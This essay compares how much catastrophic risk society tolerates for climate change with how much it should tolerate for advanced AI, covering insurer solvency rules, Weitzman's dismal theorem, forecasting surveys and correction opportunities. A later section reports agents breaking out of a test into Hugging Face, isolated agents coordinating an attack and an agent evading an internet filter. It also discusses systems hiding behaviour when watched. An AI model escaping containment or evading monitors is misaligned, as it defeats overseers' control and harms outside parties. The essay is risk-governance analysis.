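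The conclusion of Bettis and colleagues holds if ruin starts at 2°C of warming, but not if it starts at 4°C. Someone who thinks ruin starts at 4°C could use the insurers' rule to argue that current policies are safe enough.

Applying the 1-in-200 standard for insurers to the whole world would be a mistake, because regulators chose it for failures that others can repair. When an insurer fails, its customers can usually move to another company or claim compensation. Before that point, it can raise new capital or stop selling policies, and its risk is assessed afresh each year. Most insurers also hold more capital than the minimum. No one can bail out the world, and the CO2 it emits in one year is still there in the next. If regulators allowed a 1-in-200 chance of human extinction every year, the chance over a century would be 39 percent.

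The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British actuaries' professional body, has published a series of reports based on the comparison with insurance, mostly with the University of Exeter. *Climate Scorpion* urged policymakers to consider the risk of climate "ruin" and to stop treating severe impacts as tail risks, according to Urquhart's *Climate 'ruin' should be considered by policymakers, IFoA says*. The next report, *Planetary Solvency* (2025), takes its name from the idea that people depend on nature as an insurer depends on its capital. It argues that current climate targets accept large risks that hardly anyone has recognised, including triggering several tipping points, according to World Energy Data's *Current climate policies risk catastrophic societal and economic impacts*.

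News coverage highlighted a 50 percent loss of world GDP between 2070 and 2090. One statement in Actuarial Post's *Current climate policies risk catastrophic impacts* says the method "shows" this will happen unless policy changes, while the summary in World Energy Data says only that the economy "could" face it. The difference matters because most published estimates are far lower and only a few exceed 50 percent. The headline figure also comes without a probability. A solvency test needs both a loss and its probability, so the figure alone isn't enough to determine whether the world would fail one.

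In January 2026 the two institutions followed with *Parasol Lost*, which argues that air pollution hides about 0.5°C of warming and that the planet may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than many models assume (University of Exeter, 2026). This resembles James Hansen's case for a high climate sensitivity, which other evidence partly contradicts. But a risk manager's plan should still work if Hansen is right, even if the chance of that is only one in ten.

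### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some economists go further and argue that the worst cases should dominate the whole decision. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave this idea a mathematical form that he called the dismal theorem. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the past contains few or no examples of extreme warming.
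2. This makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if the spread were known. On a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of landing more than six standard deviations above the middle is about one in a billion. If the spread is an estimate from only about five observations, the chance is nearer one in 1,100. Statisticians call this a fat tail, because the probability shrinks slowly as the outcomes get worse.
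3. Each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. With an ordinary assumption about risk aversion, someone who has lost 99 percent of their consumption values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as before.
4. To find the expected loss, an economist multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, every worse outcome adds more to the total than the one before it, and the total has no finite bound.

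In an illustration with invented numbers, harm triples with each degree of warming. In one case the probability halves with each degree, and in the other it falls faster and faster, as on a bell curve.

| Warming | Harm | Slowly falling probability | Expected harm | Quickly falling probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5°C | 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 5–6°C | 3 | 2% | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
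| 6–7°C | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.08% | 0.007 |
| 7–8°C | 27 | 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.004% | 0.001 |
| 8–9°C | 81 | 0.25% | 0.20 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 |
| Total so far | | | 0.53 | | 0.07 |

With the quickly falling probabilities, an economist can stop the calculation at 7°C and leave out almost none of the total. With the slowly falling ones, the total depends mainly on where the economist stops. It is 0.53 at 9°C and 35 at 19°C.

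It also depends on how harm grows at temperatures nobody has experienced. Weitzman compares two formulas for economic damage that are almost identical for mild warming. If both give a 3 percent loss at 3°C of warming, one gives a 58 percent loss at 20°C and the other 74 percent (author's arithmetic). Data on present-day warming couldn't show which formula is better, and both seem optimistic at 20°C.

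Weitzman's own odds now look too high. He put the chance of warming eventually passing 10°C at about 5 percent and the chance of it passing 20°C at about 1 percent, while calling such figures "unbelievably crude". They start from a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, but the IPCC's 2021 range implies only about a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 6°C. This weakens the case for drastic action but does not affect the mathematics.

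### What survival is worth

Taken literally, an unbounded expected loss means that people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not believe that. He set a floor on how much people can lose, using an estimate of what survival is worth to them. With his assumptions, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe is

share = pV ÷ (1 + pV)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and V is the value of survival, in multiples of a year's consumption. Studies of how much people will pay for their own safety suggest that V is about 100 for one person's life. Weitzman thought that the value for civilisation must be much higher and tried 1,000, which gives 83 percent of consumption for a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The other entries are the author's arithmetic:

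| Chance of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.1% (Ord's estimate for climate) | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001% (Halstead's estimate) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

With the same climate science, Ord's estimate could justify giving up a tenth of the world's consumption or most of it, depending on V.

William Nordhaus, whose DICE model Weitzman was implicitly criticising, granted that the choice of probability distribution is important. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and found that it leads to absurd results. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that the theorem implies the world should be willing to pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was spending perhaps $4 million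 a year on finding dangerous asteroids.

The asteroid example is evidence against the theorem without a floor, but not against Weitzman's numbers. With V at 1,000 and world consumption at roughly $80 trillion a year, removing that risk is worth less than $1 million under the formula. For it to be worth $10 trillion, V would have to be about 14 billion. The argument from the $4 million also relies on revealed preference, and low spending on asteroids may just mean that governments have neglected them.

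Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, objected in 2011 that the theorem requires an extra dollar to become infinitely valuable as people approach total ruin, which he thought made little sense. If that value has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one, depending on the ceiling and on how damage grows.

Weitzman had anticipated this objection. He agreed that a ceiling removes the infinity, but pointed out that the answer is then a large number that depends heavily on a ceiling nobody knows how to set. All three economists accept that the result depends on the value of survival. Nordhaus and Pindyck see this as a reason not to base policy on the theorem, while Weitzman saw it as a reason to distrust any precise cost-benefit estimate that leaves out the worst cases. Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz side with Weitzman,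 and told The Intercept that economists cannot act as if they know the probabilities of extreme climate events.

### Other catastrophes with tails

Nordhaus and Pindyck also argued that other risks besides climate change carry a small chance of catastrophe. A society that gave up 83 percent of its consumption to avoid one catastrophe would have 17 percent left to live on and to deal with all the others, so it cannot apply the theorem to each danger separately.

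Weitzman's paper lists "runaway computer systems", which are AI or something close to it, among about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change. The others are biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). He allows that each may deserve its own analysis, but he doesn't think any of them is nearly as critical as climate change, and he admits this may be "little more than raw intuition".

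He gives reasons for only two of them and says nothing more about computers. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to narrow the probability to a very small number. Countless mutations have already occurred in nature, so an artificial gene from a genetically modified crop is unlikely to take over in the wild. In both cases, experience or theory limits how fat the tail can be.

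By Weitzman's own criterion, advanced AI would now be hard to dismiss. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and no accepted theory rules out the worst outcomes. This doesn't show that the probability is high, but it does mean that developers and governments can't treat it as zero just because it is hard to estimate, a habit he criticised in his fellow economists.

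### What this view implies for AI

On this view, a government should apply the risk manager's method directly to AI, starting from a harm such as a million deaths or human extinction. It would not use the climate odds to choose the permitted probability of that harm.

The hard step is choosing the limit. A simple rule would lower the permitted probability in proportion to the number of deaths. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the loosest limit that regulators use is one in a million a year. The same rule gives one in a billion for a million deaths and about one in 8 trillion for everyone alive. The last figure is useless in practice because no developer could ever demonstrate that a system met it. It is tens of thousands of times lower than the yearly chance of the kind of giant asteroid impact that Weitzman mentions, which is about one in 100 million. A workable limit for extinction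 would have to be looser, and a government would have to defend it by weighing the benefits of AI against the harm from delay. That would again require putting a value on survival, which people disagree about.

The insurers' rule is more useful as a guide to enforcing a limit on AI risk than to setting one. If an insurer's capital falls below the required level, European supervisors can demand a recovery plan within two months, and if it falls much further they can withdraw the insurer's licence. They step in before the company is ruined, whereas UNEP could only loosen its 1.5°C benchmark. A tolerance for AI risk would be just as easy to loosen unless a regulator could stop a developer from training or releasing a model before the estimated risk passed the limit.

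## Where climate and AI differ, and which way each difference points

Each of the three views assumes that climate and AI are alike in some respect. If society accepted the climate odds, those odds apply only to an AI risk that is equally severe and equally well understood. If nobody accepted them, the comparison depends on whether AI developers face the same collective-action problem that governments face with emissions. If governments managed the climate badly, it depends on whether anyone could manage AI better. Five differences between climate and AI bear on these assumptions, and not all of them support a stricter tolerance for AI risk.

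### How well anyone knows the odds

Scientists can check warming projections against measurements. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the comparison accounted for actual greenhouse gas levels. Nobody has checked the odds of an AI catastrophe in this way. Saeri and colleagues describe their 272 experts' percentages as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

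AI researchers also disagree widely. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) was 5 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the survey's answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Public figures are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist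 Roman Yampolskiy, although the people listed did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

| What people are estimating | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (IPCC's 90% range) | 2°C | 5°C | 2.5 |
| Chance of passing 4°C on a path like the current one | 0.6% | 4% | 7 |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change (Halstead and Ord) | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (sceptical and concerned groups) | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |

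The rows are not strictly comparable, since one is a statistical range and another is two people's opinions. But disagreement grows as the question moves from temperature to human survival, including within climate research. The odds of a climate catastrophe also rest on judgement, because there is no model, checked against observation, for predicting how many states would collapse at 4°C. Climate researchers have a well-tested way to estimate warming from emissions, and AI has no equivalent, but estimating the chance of catastrophe beyond that first step is guesswork in both cases.

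Asking AI systems for their opinion does not help. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, so someone who consulted several chatbots could wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

It is also hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Some questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have since been answered. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by now, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried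 about extinction, underestimated it more. But across all 38 answered questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk. Many of those questions were about energy technology or weapons, so a good score on them is weak evidence of understanding AI.

A risk limit needs a safety margin when the estimates are unreliable. Suppose a regulator permits a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and a developer's estimate is also 0.1 percent. If that estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low, the true chance is 0.1, 0.01 or 1 percent, which averages 0.37 percent. The developer would need an estimate of about 0.03 percent to bring the average down to 0.1 percent. If the estimate could be off only by a factor of two, the average would be 0.12 percent, and the developer would need little margin.

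The poor estimates of AI risk are a reason to set a stricter tolerance than a climate target would suggest, but only slightly stricter than a tolerance for climate catastrophe, where the estimates are also poor. The margin would shrink if the AI estimates were mostly too high, for instance because worried people are more likely to answer surveys. It would grow if developers made their own estimates, because a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

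A track record would narrow the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated in 2026 that if AI ever causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. One such forecast proves little, but the results of many would show whether the experts overestimate or underestimate moderate harms, though not whether they are right about extinction.

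### Graded harm and total loss

Damage from warming rises gradually. Under the formula in Nordhaus's 2016 model, warming of 2.1°C instead of 2.0°C costs the world another 0.1 percent of its income, and 4.0°C instead of 3.9°C costs almost 0.2 percent (author's arithmetic). A government that misses its limit slightly therefore does slightly more harm, and cutting emissions late is still better than not cutting them.

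In the worst AI scenarios, the loss could be total. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two ways this could happen that worry experts. People could use extremely powerful AI as a weapon, for example to make biological or chemical weapons, or they could lose control of it.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models how harm of this kind might occur. In the model, some property of an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it or how independently it acts, varies at random around a critical value. There is no loss below that value, but above it the system jumps to a different state in which the loss can be enormous. The chance of a huge loss is therefore nearly the same as the chance of crossing the critical value.

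Under a carbon budget, the chance of missing the temperature target is much higher than the chance of disaster, because most of the possible misses are small. If AI harm behaved as Perrier describes, a one-in-three chance of missing a safety target would be close to a one-in-three chance of disaster.

But Perrier assumes the jump and has no data on AI systems that would show one. Even the paper's example formula does not produce a jump. There, the system's distance from its safe state grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so it rises steeply at first but starts from zero.

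Many AI harms are also graded. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale that defined "substantial" physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" harm as up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm as anything beyond that. Smaller disasters look much more likely than huge ones. The median expert on the standing panel gave a 62 percent chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. The median estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Climate change also has thresholds, such as those of the ice sheets.

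How much a government should lower the odds it tolerates to account for severity depends on which climate figure it starts from. Britain's 1 percent limit on the chance of 4°C of warming would be much too lax for human extinction, whereas Ord's 1 in 1,000 already concerns existential catastrophe and needs no adjustment for severity. For smaller harms, such as errors in power grids or ordinary cyberattacks, a government could reasonably accept higher odds, as it does elsewhere.

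Records of AI incidents might show which pattern is right. If harms range smoothly from small to large, researchers can estimate the probability of rare large ones from the frequency of small ones, as insurers do with floods. But they cannot do this if the worst outcome requires an ability that no present system has, however long the record of small incidents.

### What would serve as AI's thermometer

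Every year Forster and many colleagues update twelve sets of climate indicators, using more than 40 datasets. The updates let anyone see how close the world is to its limit, and scientists can revise the carbon budget accordingly. However, Forster notes that political and funding decisions threaten some of the measurements.

The temperature record also takes a long time to show that the planet is unusually sensitive to CO2. At 42 billion tonnes a year, CO2 adds about 0.19°C of warming a decade if TCRE has its central value of 0.45, and 0.26°C if it is 0.63. After twenty years the difference is only 0.15°C (author's arithmetic), and changes in air pollution could easily hide it. Forster can currently narrow the rate of human-caused warming only to between 0.2 and 0.4°C a decade. In those twenty years the world would emit 840 billion tonnes, almost the whole budget for a 67 percent chance of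 staying below 2°C. Other evidence, such as data on past climates, can give an earlier warning, but governments would still have to act before the temperature record confirmed it. By then some losses, such as the melting of an ice sheet, might be irreversible.

AI has no single measure like temperature. Koessler and colleagues consider three candidates:

- Computing power is easy to measure and forecast before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.
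- Tests of what a model can do are a better proxy, and developers already rely on them.
- Estimates of risk itself would be ideal, but Koessler and colleagues call them "highly unreliable".

Incident counts are another possible measure. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) mentions a tracker that covers more than 1,400 incidents. But the count can rise simply because more people use AI, and it is a poor measure of a danger that has not yet caused any harm. To work like a thermometer, a measure would have to rise well before a catastrophe, have a known relation to it, and be checkable by someone other than the developer. None of these candidates meets all three conditions.

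Warning signs can still appear without a good way to measure the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported the breach as a model "breaking containment". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

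OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got past the filter that limited its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

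These incidents are evidence that an AI system can misbehave seriously without causing a catastrophe, and that a developer can respond within weeks. In one respect, responding is easier than correcting climate policy, because a company can switch off a model, whereas CO2 stays in the air after a power station closes. But OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably been responsible for the first breach, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The September incident shows that the first corrections were not enough. The agents also left traces that investigators could read, which a more capable system might avoid.

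### The same 1 percent, with and without correction

Suppose a plan has a 1 percent chance of being on a dangerous course that always ends in catastrophe unless someone corrects it. If nobody can correct it, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent. Now suppose people get ten opportunities to notice the danger and change course, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.03 percent.

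| Chances to observe and correct (author's arithmetic) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Ten, each with a 10% probability of success | 0.35% |
| Ten, each with a 30% probability of success | 0.03% |
| Ten at 30%, but half of the dangerous courses give no sign | 0.51% |
| Ten at 30%, but the damage is permanent after the third | 0.34% |

Chances to correct course help much less if they can all fail for the same reason. In the fourth row, half of the dangerous courses stay hidden from every inspection, as they might if an AI system behaved well whenever it was being watched. Ten inspections do little better than halve the risk. The last row is closer to an ice sheet, where people may understand the danger well by the time it is too late to act.

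Someone who accepts a 1 percent climate risk because there will be ten good opportunities to reduce it is accepting a final risk of 0.03 percent. The equivalent tolerance for an AI risk with no such opportunities is therefore 0.03 percent, about 35 times stricter than 1 percent.

The 1 to 4 percent chance of passing 4°C on the current-policies path assumes that governments never change their policies. The AI researchers surveyed estimated the probability of extinction without any such assumption, so their answers should already allow for safeguards added later. Comparing the two directly makes society look more tolerant of disaster than it is. Ord's estimates do not have this problem, because both allow for how people are likely to respond.

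A 30 percent chance of success per attempt may be too high for climate policy. Governments have had IPCC reports since 1990, and emissions have still risen. At 10 percent per attempt, the climate risk falls only to 0.35 percent, and the AI equivalent would be about 3 times stricter instead of 35 times.

Because climate and AI differ in how problems can be corrected, the tolerance for AI risk should be stricter where a system could do irreversible harm quickly or conceal what it is doing, and can be looser where problems show up early and the developer can withdraw the model. Forecasters on the standing panel disagree about which case is more common. Some expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity.

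Developers could collect evidence on this now by planting dangerous behaviour in test systems, without telling the monitoring team, and recording how often and how quickly the team finds it. Real incidents also provide evidence, especially if records show whether the developer or the victim noticed first. A high detection rate would support a looser tolerance, but only for systems no better at hiding dangerous behaviour than those tested.

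### What people already depend on

Most of the climate risk comes from things people use every day. About 73 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 came from fossil fuels, according to Forster, and most of the rest came from farming, deforestation and industries such as cement. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 over its remaining normal life. That is more than three-quarters of the 2026 carbon budget for a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C. A government that wanted much better odds would have to close power stations and factories early, and many people would suffer if it closed them before replacements were ready.

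Much of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so people don't depend on them as they depend on fossil fuels for heating. This suggests that society may accept the chance of failure in climate targets because giving up fossil fuels quickly would cause hardship. That would not be a reason to take on a similar risk by building new AI systems.

Nuclear safety targets are already stricter for new reactors than for existing ones. In 1999 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target of no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years for existing reactors, and one in 100,000 for future reactors. The group made the second target ten times stricter because designing a new plant to be safer costs far less than rebuilding an old one. If governments applied the same ratio to AI, they would divide the risk accepted for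 climate by ten.

One can reply that doing without new AI systems also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the same panel's estimates of some of the benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one.

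Suppose a government delays rapid progress by ten years, and about 1.1 million more people die from the three diseases each year as a result, or 11 million in all. A catastrophe that wiped out a tenth of humanity would kill 820 million people. In expectation, the delay then saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1.3 percentage points.

The second row of the table assumes, far more generously, that rapid progress would give ten more years of life to everyone who dies during the delay. It also assumes 62 million deaths a year and 40 years of life lost for each person killed in a catastrophe.

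| What a ten-year delay costs (author's arithmetic) | Cut in risk that justifies it, if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | If it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million lives a year from three diseases | 1.3 percentage points | 0.13 points |
| Ten years of life for everyone who dies during the delay | 19 points | 1.9 points |

The panel's median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The benefit of a delay that removed this whole difference would easily outweigh the deaths from the three diseases. It would not outweigh the loss of the longer lives if the catastrophes killed only a tenth of humanity, but it would if a large share of them killed everyone. Counting people in later centuries would make the case for delay much stronger.

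The benefits may deserve less weight. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be decisive against the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. They also expected longer life and higher incomes to go disproportionately to the rich, and life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat. But a delay might not reduce the risk if developers and governments did nothing useful with the time.

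The starting point is therefore a reason to set a stricter tolerance, but the forgone benefits partly offset it. The size of the offset depends on whether the benefits require the dangerous systems. If specialised models can find the new medicines, a government can ban the riskiest general-purpose systems and lose little. Researchers could test this by comparing how specialised and general-purpose systems perform on the same medical problems.

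People are also coming to depend on AI. The expert panel predicted that the average American chatbot user would want to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. As businesses and hospitals build their work around these systems, withdrawing one will become more like closing a power station, so it is easier to settle on a limit before that happens.

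### How many people have to agree

Billions of people cause climate change by heating their homes, travelling and buying food, and no single decision could stop it. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI risk could come largely from a small number of decisions by a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

Governments can quickly impose restrictions on those companies. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's panel had just given a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

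The number of decision-makers affects how much risk is tolerable because some regulators require companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Reducing climate risk depends on changing how billions of people live, whereas a few companies could reduce AI risk by delaying a release or spending more on safety tests. By that standard, a level of risk that is tolerable from the world's energy use could be intolerable from a few firms that could have reduced it.

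Consent points in the same direction. Most people exposed to climate change also burn some fossil fuel and benefit from it, even if the island states benefit very little. Hardly anyone exposed to an AI catastrophe has any say in what developers build. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set a limit, because a company that set its own would be deciding how much danger other people must bear.

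Even a small number of AI developers can face the same collective-action problem as countries that burn coal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If one country set a strict tolerance and its developers lost their lead to less careful ones abroad, the total risk might not fall. Ten companies in three countries should find it easier to agree than 190-odd governments did in Paris, but a single company could also cause an agreement to fail.

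Releasing a model can make AI risk depend on many people's decisions, as climate risk does. If a developer lets anyone download the model, millions of people can decide how to use or modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A strict limit on the risk of misuse would therefore be easiest to enforce before release, while only a small group controls the model.

This argument for a stricter tolerance holds only while few organisations can build the most dangerous systems. Governments can monitor this by tracking how much computing power such a system needs and who can buy it. If that computing power became cheap enough for thousands of groups to buy, a limit on AI risk could become as hard to enforce as the 1.5°C limit.
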